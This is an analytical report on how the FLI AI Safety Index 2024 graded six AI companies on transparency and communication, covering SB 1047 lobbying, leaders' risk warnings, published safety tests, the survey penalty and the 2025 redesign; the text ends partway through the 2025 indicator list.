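# How the FLI AI Safety Index 2024 graded AI companies on transparency and communication

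## How the index was set up and how a transparency grade was reached

The AI Safety Index grades artificial-intelligence companies on how they handle safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathers the evidence, and outside experts use it to assign letter grades. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, appeared on 11 December 2024. Seven reviewers graded six companies in six categories, which FLI calls domains, and no company did better than a C overall. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the highest score in the Transparency & Communication domain but the second-lowest overall.

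FLI was founded in 2014 and has staff in the United States and Europe. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, said the index was meant to give the public a clear picture of where the companies stand on safety (Hardin, 2024, *AI Safety Index Released*). FLI also intended the grades to give the companies an incentive to improve.

It picked companies that it expected to be able to build the most powerful models by 2025: Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). It included Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, so that the index would represent leading companies worldwide. The evidence on each company falls under 42 indicators, an indicator being one kind of evidence, such as lobbying on safety laws. They spread unevenly over the domains:

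- Risk Assessment, 6 indicators
- Current Harms, 9
- Safety Frameworks, 8
- Existential Safety Strategy, 4
- Governance & Accountability, 10
- Transparency & Communication, 5

FLI wanted indicators that academics and policy specialists widely recognise and that show differences between the companies. It left out safety precautions if the evidence could not distinguish one company from another. This makes the ranking clearer, but a practice that all six companies shared, good or bad, was less likely to affect the grades.

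Tegmark invited the reviewers, who worked as volunteers. They were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and David Krueger; Tegan Maharaj, who works on responsible AI at HEC Montréal; the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh; Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at Berkeley; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth group Encode Justice. On the web page for the edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), FLI explains that it sought reviewers from academia rather than industry to reduce conflicts of interest. This addresses commercial interests but does less about shared opinions. Revanur's group campaigns for AI regulation, and FLI's biography of Krueger lists advocacy on the risk of human extinction from AI. Shared opinions would hardly matter in most domains, but in Transparency & Communication a company's support for regulation and its warnings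 of catastrophe both count towards the grade.

### From evidence to grades

FLI collected evidence from 14 May to 27 November 2024. Most of it came from public material such as research papers, policy documents and news articles. FLI also sent the companies an 85-question survey, which only xAI and Zhipu AI filled in.

FLI then set out the evidence in grading sheets, one for each domain. Each sheet is mostly a table, with a column for each company, a row for each indicator and links to the original sources. FLI sent the sheets to the panel after it stopped collecting evidence on 27 November. The report came out on 11 December, so the reviewers had less than two weeks to read the evidence and grade the companies.

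Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade and could add a short justification and suggestions for improvement. FLI told the panel to grade on an absolute scale, meaning against a written description of each letter and not just against the other companies. The grading sheets were not entirely consistent with that instruction, because FLI had coloured the cells for several indicators to show which companies did best and worst. FLI also told reviewers to hold larger companies and industry leaders to a higher standard, since stronger models probably carry more risk, so a reviewer could give two companies different letters for the same conduct.

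Under the instructions, xAI and Zhipu AI, the smaller firms, were also due a bonus of a third of a grade step. In its later account of the method, FLI described the bonus as a third of a point, which is about three times as much. FLI dropped the bonus for simplicity and says this did not affect the ranking. However, a third of a point would have raised both companies from C to C+ in Transparency & Communication.

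Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit and use their own knowledge. FLI chose a subset of the panel to grade Current Harms and Existential Safety Strategy. It invited all seven reviewers to grade the other domains, though some graded only the ones they knew best. Every domain had at least four graders. FLI does not say how many graded Transparency & Communication, and the spaces for individual grades on the sheets in its appendix are blank, so readers cannot tell whether a C was unanimous or an average of Bs and Ds.

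FLI averaged the letter grades by converting them to the American grade-point scale: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Later editions, including the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), use the same values. Adjacent grades are mostly 0.3 apart. With four to seven graders, a reviewer who changes a company's grade by one such step changes its average by roughly 0.04 to 0.08.

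### What counted as transparency

The grading sheet for this domain, which FLI headed "Communications & Transparency", had five indicators:

- lobbying for or against specific AI safety laws;
- testimony to policymakers, and whether company leaders used it to warn of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction;
- what company leaders tell the public about catastrophic risk;
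- results from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a separate Stanford-led index that scores developers' disclosure on 100 yes-or-no indicators, in its edition of May 2024;
- published safety evaluations, that is, where and at what length a company reports its tests for harmful behaviour or abilities.

For the testimony, FLI picked the most explicit statements on risk that it had found. That row therefore showed reviewers how explicitly a company's leaders had been willing to discuss risk with lawmakers, but not how often they did so.

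The sheet also had an entry on whether the company had cooperated with FLI's own questionnaire. FLI asked the reviewers to ignore this entry because FLI would make its own deduction for companies that had not engaged.

The reviewers also had a description of each letter. These are the descriptions in paraphrase, with their parts separated into columns:

| Grade | Stance on safety regulation | Openness | Catastrophic risk |
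|---|---|---|---|
| A | Campaigns for it | Exemplary | Often raises the subject unprompted |
| B | Actively supports it | Strong | Raises the subject unprompted |
| C | Its lobbyists usually oppose it | Moderate | Has acknowledged the possibility |
| D | Opposes it | (no description) | Does not acknowledge it |
| F | Actively tries to block it | (no description) | Disparages the concern |

The scale thus uses one letter grade to cover what the company wants from lawmakers, how much it discloses, and whether it admits that AI could be catastrophic. Only disclosure is transparency in the everyday sense. The Risk Assessment scale is simpler because reviewers only have to place a company on a single range, from a comprehensive understanding of the risks at A to no serious engagement at F.

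A combined scale works if companies that do well on one condition also do well on the others. A company that backs safety laws and often warns about catastrophe but publishes no safety tests meets two of the three conditions for an A and fails the third, so none of the five grade descriptions fits it. A company that publishes its tests at length and concedes the danger but fights every safety bill fits a B or better on openness and a D or an F on policy. xAI resembled the first company and OpenAI the second. FLI gave no rule for such cases, so each reviewer had to decide privately how to grade them, and the average mixes those decisions.

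The table's descriptions of D and F cover a company's politics and public statements but not its openness, so a reviewer who followed them could not grade a company below C for secrecy alone. That reviewer would also have to give an F to a company with excellent disclosure if it tried to block regulation and ridiculed the risk. FLI called the descriptions a rough rubric, and reviewers could depart from them, but they were the panel's only common standard.

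The choice of evidence leans the same way, though less strongly. Of the five indicators, one (lobbying) concerns regulation, two (testimony and leaders' statements) concern catastrophic risk, and two (the FMTI and the published evaluations) concern openness. A reviewer who weighted them equally would have based two fifths of the grade on disclosure. In FLI's defence, the domain has "Communication" in its name, and what a chief executive tells a legislature about danger is a kind of openness, but support for a particular bill is harder to count as either transparency or communication.

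### The scores and their letters

The scores below include FLI's deductions for not engaging with the questionnaire. The fourth column, calculated from FLI's figures, shows the letter grade whose value is closest to the score.

| Company | Score | FLI's letter | Nearest letter | Overall score and letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2.23 | C | C+ | 0.75, D- |
| Zhipu AI | 2.17 | C | C+ | 1.11, D |
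| Anthropic | 1.63 | D+ | C- | 2.13, C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.13 | D | D | 1.55, D+ |
| OpenAI | 0.88 | D- | D | 1.32, D+ |
| Meta | 0 | F | F | 0.65, F |

FLI does not explain how it turned scores into letters, but it appears to have rounded down, giving each company the highest letter whose value its score reached. Anthropic received a D+ for a score of 1.63, which is 0.07 short of a C-. All 36 domain letters and all six overall letters in the report fit this rule. The clearest case is in Risk Assessment, where Anthropic scored 2.67 and received a C+, although a B- is worth 2.7.

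Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised four of the six companies by one step in Transparency & Communication without changing the order of the six. Letters can also hide or exaggerate differences, since two companies with a C may be almost 0.3 apart while a D+ and a C- may differ by 0.01. The F band is the widest, covering scores from 0 up to 0.7, because the scale has no letter between F and D-. The scores are better for comparing companies, but they do not support fine distinctions either. xAI leads Zhipu AI by 0.06, and if only four reviewers graded the domain, one reviewer changing a grade by a single step would be enough to reverse their order.

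The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) exists as two PDFs, the original from 11 December 2024 and a later file from 27 May 2025, although both covers carry the December date. In the later file, FLI corrected a sentence on carbon offsets that had named Meta twice and left out Anthropic, and added a line to the table of contents and a back cover. The scores, scale, evidence and survey answers for Transparency & Communication are the same in both.

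The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. For Anthropic, in the order of the domains listed above, the sum is:

(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) / 6 = 12.79 / 6 ≈ 2.13

The same calculation reproduces FLI's overall figures for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. For Zhipu AI and Meta, it gives a result about 0.015 above the published figure, which is slightly more than rounding could produce but too little to change either letter grade.

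The six domains have equal weight, so the five indicators of Transparency & Communication determine a sixth of the overall score, as much as the ten indicators of Governance & Accountability. xAI's domain scores add up to 4.50, and nearly half of that, 2.23, comes from this domain. Without it, xAI would average 0.45 and Meta 0.80, and xAI would replace Meta at the bottom of the index.

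## What the reviewers saw and why they graded each company as they did

FLI's evidence for Transparency & Communication fills four pages, mostly short summaries with links to the sources. xAI looked good on lobbying and public warnings but bad on disclosure, while Meta looked bad on lobbying and public warnings but good on disclosure.

### Lobbying on SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

The lobbying evidence was mainly about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. As Kohler (2024) explains in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold of computing power. Their developers would have had to:

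- write a safety plan and publish it with redactions;
- check before release whether the model could help someone cause mass casualties or attack critical infrastructure;
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
- hire an outside auditor every year.

The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), about two months before the reviewers began grading.

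OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that the risk of AI-assisted weapons is a national security matter for federal agencies, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, since OpenAI objected to a state enforcing the rules but hardly at all to what the rules would require. In the same letter, OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported, one of which would strengthen the new US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. FLI left these three bills out of the grading sheet.

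Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's worst places to develop AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Meta said the bill would deter innovation. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, argued that developers would be less willing to release models this way if they feared liability for what others did with their code.

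Anthropic first asked for amendments. It objected mainly to a new state agency that would have issued detailed guidance, backed by enforcement before any harm had occurred. The legislature dropped the agency and narrowed the enforcement. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. FLI told the reviewers that Anthropic had lobbied to "water down" the bill, and some of the bill's supporters saw the changes the same way. Anthropic thought the original was too rigid for a field without established best practices.

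For xAI, FLI recorded only that Musk had publicly supported the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also names him among the bill's supporters. FLI found nothing on lobbying by Zhipu AI.

The lobbying evidence also covered the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), OpenAI lobbied EU institutions not to classify ChatGPT as high-risk, a category with stricter duties, and Google and Meta lobbied on the law as well. FLI claimed that all three companies' motive was to evade regulation, but it did not include their explanations.

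Three of the seven reviewers had already taken sides in favor of SB 1047, although FLI does not say whether all three graded this domain. Bengio and Russell signed the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation, and Revanur's group, Encode Justice, co-sponsored it. Other experts disagreed, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that the bill would hold back open models and academic research. A panel that included her might have been easier on the companies that opposed the bill.

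### Warnings from company leaders

Anthropic had the fullest record of warnings about catastrophic risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in July 2023 that AI capable of large-scale destruction could exist as soon as 2025. In November 2024 he called for mandatory safety tests before release. He has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in May 2023 that regulation would be critical and that the technology could "go quite wrong". He has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but FLI noted that he has focused on the benefits in his recent posts. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind have discussed extreme risks in interviews. FLI found no testimony from their company and no explicit warnings from the leaders of its parent company, Google.

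Musk warned US governors about AI in 2017. In September 2023 he told senators that it was a risk to civilisation and called for a federal agency to oversee it. Much of his long record on AI risk predates xAI, which he founded in 2023, so it is better evidence of his own views than of how the company communicates.

FLI also checked who had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It found four leaders from Anthropic, three each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two co-founders of xAI, and nobody from Meta. Zhipu AI's chief executive and chief scientist had each signed a similar international statement in 2024. The chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed one that warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes".

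Musk was not among the xAI signatories that FLI listed, but he had signed a different letter, FLI's own 2023 call for a pause in training the largest models. TIME reported that it drew 30,000 signatures. FLI listed his signature among the evidence for xAI, so the reviewers saw support for an FLI campaign presented as a sign of good communication. Outside reviewers set the grades as a safeguard, although FLI chose the reviewers and the evidence. The panel showed little sign of favouring Musk in general, since it gave xAI an F in four of the other five domains.

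Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, by contrast, had called fears about human extinction "preposterously ridiculous" and accused others of fear-mongering. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, he said that people would use AI, like every technology, for good and bad ends, but he did not explicitly mention catastrophe. FLI noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not publicly warned of catastrophic risks either.

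### Published safety tests

For safety evaluations, FLI listed each company's main documents and the pages that report test results. Many of these documents are system cards or model cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. The totals below count every page in the ranges that FLI gave.

| Company | Newest flagship model | Pages on that model | Pages on earlier models |
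|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1, plus 40 by the US and UK governments | 25 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 30 | 41 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 38, plus a 44-page appendix |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | 53 | none listed |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | 1 | none listed |
| xAI | Grok-2 | none | none |

Page counts are a crude measure, because a long document can report weak tests. FLI pointed out to the reviewers that 35 of Meta's 53 pages are a paper on cybersecurity, and that only two pages of its Llama 3 paper cover biological and cyber risks. Even so, the crudeness of the measure is unlikely to explain the difference between Meta, with 53 pages, and xAI, for which FLI entered "None".

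The 40 pages on Claude come from a joint test by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, which examined an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its safeguards in place, before its release. The reviewers gave Anthropic extra credit for allowing the test. According to FLI's evidence for the Risk Assessment domain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also gave outsiders early access. OpenAI gave two independent testing groups, Apollo Research and METR, several weeks with o1 before its release, and Google DeepMind gave access to a government body, probably the UK institute. The Claude test stood out because governments ran it and published a long, detailed report.

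Zhipu AI had published a single page of results. It also told FLI that it shares its pre-release assessments, including its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, with the Chinese government, which may help regulators but doesn't inform the public.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measured

For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (May 2024), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues asked the companies to submit reports. Two researchers scored each report independently, and the companies could contest the results.

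The indicators fall into three groups. "Upstream" covers what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. "Model" covers the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and "downstream" covers its release and use. FLI gave the reviewers the three subtotals for each company, which add up as follows:

| Company and model scored | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total (of 100) |
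|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | 15 | 25 | 20 | 60 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | 7 | 21 | 23 | 51 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 7 | 20 | 22 | 49 |
| Google, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6 | 18 | 23 | 47 |

Meta is the only one of the four that scored above the average of 58 for all 14 developers in that edition. Its lead comes mainly from the upstream group, where it has more than twice as many points as any of the other three. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies that release their models openly, as Meta does, disclose more about data and labour, while companies that keep their models closed disclose more about risks and how they reduce them. Meta's 60 is therefore good evidence that it was open about how it built Llama 2, but weaker evidence that it was open about the model's risks. Llama 2 is also older than Llama 3.1, the model FLI assessed.

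FLI entered "No information available" for both xAI and Zhipu AI, although their situations differed. The Stanford-led team had invited 19 companies to submit reports. xAI was one of the five that did not, while Zhipu AI had not been invited. A reviewer who relied on FLI's entry could not have known that xAI had passed up an invitation to disclose. xAI again submitted no report for the next edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so the team had to gather the information on xAI. Anthropic did not submit a report that year either.

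### The panel's reasons

FLI published a summary of the reviewers' comments for this domain but not the comments themselves. Most of it concerns lobbying and warnings.

The reviewers were seriously concerned that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had lobbied against SB 1047 and the EU AI Act. They praised xAI for supporting SB 1047. They credited every company except Meta with publicly addressing extreme risks, and singled out xAI and Anthropic for doing it well. Meta's leaders had repeatedly dismissed these risks, which notably affected its grade.

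The reviewers called for better disclosure practices across the industry and criticised xAI by name for sharing no information about its risk assessments. They praised Anthropic for the government tests and for supporting rules that promote transparency. The FMTI and the system cards do not appear in the summary. Some reviewers may have given them weight privately, but nothing FLI published shows this.

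The summary only partly explains several grades. It contains no criticism specific to Anthropic, which still received a D+. It gives no reason for placing Google DeepMind a quarter of a point above OpenAI, and it barely mentions Zhipu AI, which came second. Zhipu AI may have benefited from how little FLI found. Its leaders had acknowledged catastrophic risk, which fits the description of a C, and there was no record of lobbying to count against it.

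### Why Meta scored 0 and xAI scored highest

Meta scored 0, although it had the highest FMTI total of the six companies and had published more than 50 pages of test results. xAI scored 2.23 with no FMTI result and no published tests.

Part of the gap exists because FLI deducted points from companies that did not engage with its questionnaire, which included Meta but not xAI. Even if the deduction was a full grade point, the reviewers must have scored xAI at least 1.2 points higher than Meta. The deduction matters more to the comparison with Anthropic, which might have finished first without it.

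The rest follows from the grading scale. Meta matched both parts of the description of an F. That description does not mention openness, so Meta's disclosures could help its grade only if a reviewer departed from the scale. Musk's statements met two of the three conditions for an A, and a reviewer who balanced them against xAI's lack of openness could easily have given the company a C.

Suppose a reviewer had graded the three parts of the scale separately and averaged them. xAI might get an A for its stance on regulation, an A for its warnings and an F for openness, which averages 2.67, just short of a B-. Meta might get a B for openness and Fs for the other two parts, which averages 1.0, a D. If the reviewer had graded only openness, Meta would have ranked above xAI.

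### Whether one grade should cover openness and politics

There is a reasonable case for combining them. SB 1047 was partly a transparency bill, since it would have made companies publish their safety plans and be honest about their tests. Anthropic pointed out in its letter that nothing otherwise stopped a company from making misleading statements about either. A company that publishes its test results voluntarily but fights a legal duty to do so remains free to stop. The link is closer still for SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's bill of the following year, which requires the largest companies to disclose their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, according to his office's *What They Are Saying*.

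A combined grade can also expose companies whose lobbying contradicts what they tell the public. During the fight over SB 1047, The Nation (2024) criticized the leaders of AI companies for warning of extinction and asking for regulation, then opposing the regulation that was proposed. xAI's secrecy also hurt its score in Risk Assessment, where it received a 0 and FLI again recorded its lack of published evaluations.

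But a company can oppose a bill openly. OpenAI published its reasons for opposing SB 1047, which several Democratic members of Congress also opposed. The result also depends on which laws FLI chose. OpenAI's record on regulation would have looked more mixed if the grading sheet had included the federal bills it supported.

Grading companies on their warnings has a similar problem. If LeCun really believes that fears of extinction are ridiculous, he is being candid when he says so. The reviewers may have good reason to think he is wrong, and a chief scientist who dismisses a serious danger is a legitimate concern in a safety index. But that concern is about Meta's judgement, while a low mark for transparency suggests the company is hiding something.

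The case against combining disclosure with lobbying and public warnings in one grade is stronger, mainly because a high mark for one can make up for a low mark for the other. Musk's warnings contained no information about how Grok-2 behaved in safety tests, yet they helped offset the absence of published results. Someone who saw only the scorecard would reasonably have concluded that xAI disclosed more than Meta, which was false on both of FLI's measures of disclosure. Two separate grades would have kept the information about lobbying and warnings without creating that impression. FLI later moved lobbying to a different domain.

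## The company survey, the penalty for not answering it, and the companies' replies

FLI's survey let the companies add to the evidence about themselves. In Transparency & Communication, FLI also deducted a fixed amount from the score of any company that did not engage with the survey. FLI described the deduction in two ways, and one makes it about three times as large as the other. If the larger amount is right, the deduction probably kept Anthropic out of first place in the domain.

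### What FLI asked

The 85 questions filled seven pages, on cybersecurity, governance, transparency, risk assessment, risk mitigation, current harms and existential safety. Seven of them were optional boxes for clarifications, one at the end of each page, which left 78 substantive questions. Some needed only a yes or no, or a tick in a list. Others needed a written answer, but a company could paste in a link to a public page instead. FLI wrote that it had tried to keep the burden low, but it asked for some figures that companies seldom publish, such as their 2023 spending on outside security testing.

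The transparency page, questions 27 to 36, was mostly about what a company tells governments. FLI counted national AI Safety Institutes as part of government. Apart from the clarifications box, the page had nine questions, and seven of them asked whether the company:

- notifies the authorities before large training runs;
- shares the risk assessments it makes before training;
- shares the risk assessments it makes before release, with details of its tests and its reasons for accepting the remaining risks;
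- gives officials free access to its most capable models;
- reports security breaches;
- passes on intelligence about cyber threats;
- reports accidents and near-misses involving its models.

The other two were about access for independent safety researchers and a public explanation of how the company makes important decisions. Only the last concerned information for the general public. The grading scale did not separately cover what a company tells governments, so each reviewer had to decide how much weight to give a "yes" on this page.

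### Who replied, and how

xAI and Zhipu AI filled in the survey, and OpenAI declined to share any information. The other three companies emailed links to documents they had already published, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced in its report.

Anthropic sent 14 links, including ones on its safety policy, its security practices and its chief executive's Senate testimony. Google DeepMind sorted its links under headings that largely followed the survey's categories. Under "Transparency", it linked to a description, written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, of how it shares information and reports risks. Meta introduced its five links with the words "In the interim", which suggested it might send more, but FLI published nothing further from the company.

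The emails probably added little evidence. For example, Meta's links included the Llama 3 paper and the cybersecurity paper, the same two documents that FLI listed as Meta's published safety tests. It would also be hard to tell from a list of links whether a company warns its government before a training run.

xAI and Zhipu AI answered the transparency page as follows:

| Question | Zhipu AI | xAI |
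|---|---|---|
| 27. Notifies government of large training runs | Yes | No |
| 28. Shares pre-training risk assessments with government | No | No |
| 29. Shares pre-release risk assessments with government | Yes, with test details and reasons | Ticked nothing |
| 30. Gives officials free access | Yes | No |
| 31. Gives independent researchers free or cheap access | No | No answer |
| 32. Reports security breaches to government | Yes, but not near-misses | No |
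| 33. Shares cyber threat intelligence | Yes, with government | No |
| 34. Explains its governance publicly | No | "It's a PBC" |
| 35. Reports AI incidents to government | Yes | No |

Zhipu AI reported six of the seven practices that concern government, and xAI reported none. In reply to question 34, xAI said only that it is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with a legal purpose beyond profit. It did not say whether it has published an explanation.

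Zhipu AI's "yes" answers could describe either voluntary openness or legal duties, because FLI did not ask whether the law required any of the company's reporting. The reviewers noted that Zhipu AI complies with Chinese AI regulations and shares risk data with the authorities.

The tone of the two sets of answers also differed. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, wrote at least some of its answers, and he wrote as if to a colleague. When asked whether xAI had an internal body that reviews decisions to release models, he replied "Not E's style" ("E" is presumably Elon Musk). When asked whether an internal audit team checked the company's risk management, he wrote that he looks around and goes to "various random meetings". The survey also records that xAI had no cybersecurity experts working on frontier AI in February 2024, no safety team yet and no written protections for whistleblowers.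 These answers are informative, and they are fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent its own failings.

Zhipu AI replied more formally and withheld more. It answered "Not convenient to disclose" eight times, including when FLI asked what powers its board has and how dangerous a model would have to be before the company stopped making it freely available. Both companies left some of the hardest questions blank. Neither gave a plan for keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human goals, or said whether it would pause development if the risk of a global catastrophe became too high.

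### How far to trust the answers

FLI labelled the facts that it took from the survey, but it does not describe any attempt to check them. Many would have been hard to check, since outsiders cannot see what Zhipu AI tells Chinese officials. Where a comparison is possible, some answers look doubtful:

- Zhipu AI reported that it watermarks everything its models produce, but FLI noted that the company does not seem to document this on its website.
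- Zhipu AI reported 50 cybersecurity experts. Later in the survey, it described an information security centre of 50 people, 48 of whom controlled the content of its models' output. If these are the same 50 people, almost none of them worked on cybersecurity in the usual sense.
- xAI named two outside companies, Surge and Scale, when FLI asked who had tested its best model for dangerous capabilities. FLI's evidence for Risk Assessment records no tests of Grok-2 for any of the five dangerous capabilities it lists.

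Tegan Maharaj, one of the reviewers, told TIME that AI companies need independent oversight and that in-house evaluations are not enough. The company survey has the same weakness because companies use it to report on themselves.

FLI also used the answers unevenly. On the grading sheet for this domain, it listed Zhipu AI's reports to government about training runs, risk assessments, security breaches and incidents. It left out xAI's six "no" answers and Zhipu AI's own "no" on pre-training assessments. A reviewer who relied on the grading sheet would have missed these "no" answers, although reviewers also received the full survey.

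### One grade step or one grade point

FLI described the penalty for not answering the survey in two different ways. In its description of the method, the deduction was "one grade step". On the grading sheet, FLI told reviewers it would "automatically deduct one grade point" from companies that refused to return the survey. A step between neighbouring grades, such as C and C+, is worth about 0.3 on FLI's scale, while a full point, the distance from C to B, is worth 1.0.

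FLI did not resolve this in the material it published with the index. Both phrases are in the original file from December 2024, and FLI left them unchanged when it corrected the report in May 2025. On its web page for the edition, FLI describes the survey but does not mention a penalty. Hardin's press release says that the grades drew on the companies' survey responses, but does not mention the penalty or how few companies had responded.

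The penalty was more likely a full point, partly because of how FLI described a bonus that it planned for xAI and Zhipu AI and then dropped. FLI described the bonus both as a third of a "grade step" and as a third of a "point". These descriptions agree if "step" meant a whole letter, and a third of a letter, about the distance from C to C+, is a natural size for a small bonus. The penalty would then be a whole letter under both descriptions.

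A full-point deduction also fits the grading scale better than a 0.3-point one. The description of a C suits Google DeepMind and OpenAI fairly well, and both score close to a C with a full point added back, but nearer to a D with 0.3 added back. A full-point deduction would also help explain why Anthropic, which the panel praised, got a D+. This isn't proof, since the reviewers may just have been harsh about lobbying.

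The table below shows the scores under both readings, assuming that FLI penalised all four companies that did not fill in the survey and that the published scores include the deduction. FLI does not name the companies it penalised or give their scores before the deduction. The letter grades are rounded down, as FLI appears to do.

| Company | Published score | With 0.3 added back | With 1.0 added back |
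|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2.23, C | 2.23, C | 2.23, C |
| Zhipu AI | 2.17, C | 2.17, C | 2.17, C |
| Anthropic | 1.63, D+ | 1.93, C- | 2.63, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.13, D | 1.43, D+ | 2.13, C |
| OpenAI | 0.88, D- | 1.18, D | 1.88, C- |
| Meta | 0, F | unknown, at most 0.3 | unknown, at most 1.0 |

Anthropic's published score is 0.60 below xAI's, so the reviewers had originally put Anthropic ahead of xAI only if FLI deducted more than 0.60. If FLI deducted a full point, Anthropic had been first, 0.40 ahead of xAI, but if it deducted 0.3, Anthropic had been third, behind xAI and Zhipu AI. Meta's original score can't be recovered because the scale stops at 0. The reviewers may have given Meta all Fs, or a slightly better average that the deduction reduced to 0.

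The domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so a one-point deduction in it lowered a company's overall score by about 0.17, and a 0.3-point deduction lowered it by 0.05. Removing a 0.3-point deduction would not have changed the overall letter grades of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Without a one-point deduction, Google DeepMind would have risen from a D+ to a C-, and Anthropic would have just missed a C+. Meta might also have moved out of last place, ahead of xAI, but only if the reviewers had given it more than about 0.6 in this domain.

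The planned bonus would have helped xAI and Zhipu AI, the two companies that avoided the penalty. If FLI had kept the bonus, the two adjustments together could have raised their scores by 1.33 points relative to the other four companies, regardless of how the reviewers judged them.

### Whether the penalty was fair

FLI used the penalty to encourage companies to take part and to recognise the value of being open about safety practices. Without some reward for answering, a company with poor practices would do better to say nothing. xAI's candour probably hurt it in another part of the index, Governance & Accountability, where it received an F. The reviewers noted there that xAI had no internal board to review critical release decisions, as Hendrycks had told FLI. FLI printed the answers in full, so the public can read xAI's and Zhipu AI's replies to questions that the other four companies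 did not answer directly.

The deduction could encourage companies to answer only if they knew about it. FLI did not mention a deduction in the questionnaire and does not say whether it mentioned one in the invitation.

The main objection to the penalty is that it depended on whether a company answered FLI, not on what the company said. xAI kept its full score after reporting that it told the government nothing, and so did Zhipu AI after reporting six kinds of disclosure. Blank answers also carried no penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI apparently lost points, even though both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their future models before release, which is close to what FLI was asking about on the transparency page.

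FLI also seems to have treated a refusal and a partial reply alike. OpenAI sent nothing, while Google DeepMind sent a list of documents arranged largely by survey category. FLI accepted links as answers to the survey's written questions, so Google DeepMind might have avoided the penalty by pasting the same links into the form. However, matching documents to questions takes work, which three of the companies left to FLI.

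The Foundation Model Transparency Index also relied on companies to report on themselves, but it scored what they disclosed. The average score rose to 58 from 37 in the previous edition, when the team had not asked for reports (Stanford CRFM, 2024). This suggests that companies will disclose more if their score depends on it. FLI could have scored the transparency page this way, which would have put Zhipu AI well ahead of xAI on those questions.

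A deduction of 0.3 for ignoring the survey would be reasonable, as it is no more than the difference between a C and a C+. A full point for not filling in one organisation's questionnaire is much harder to justify, because it is a quarter of the distance from an F to an A and was probably large enough to decide which company came first. FLI could have avoided most of the problem by publishing the scores before and after the deduction.

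### What the companies told the press

Unlike the Stanford-led team, FLI does not say that it let the companies contest the evidence or the grades before publication. TIME asked the companies for comment when it covered the index, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI did not respond, and TIME could not reach Zhipu AI.

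## How the category became Information Sharing in 2025 and what changed in the grades

FLI published the second edition of the index on 17 July 2025 and renamed the domain "Information Sharing". Five of the six companies graded in 2024 received a better grade. Anthropic rose from a D+ to an A-, while Zhipu AI fell from a C to a D. Most of these changes probably reflect what FLI chose to measure, because much of the evidence that helped the companies in 2025 was already public when the first panel graded them.

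### What FLI changed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) moved lobbying evidence from this domain to Governance & Accountability. The reviewers gave it significant weight there and lowered the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so lobbying still affected the overall scores. FLI dropped the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). It covered published safety tests only under Risk Assessment, where it recorded how much detail each company gave.

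The domain now had six indicators:

- **System prompts:** whether the company publishes the hidden instructions that it gives its deployed models.
- **Behaviour specifications:** whether it publishes a detailed account of how its models should behave, including in difficult cases.
- **G7 Hiroshima process:** whether it has completed a voluntary questionnaire on safety and governance, launched in February 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the answers in full.
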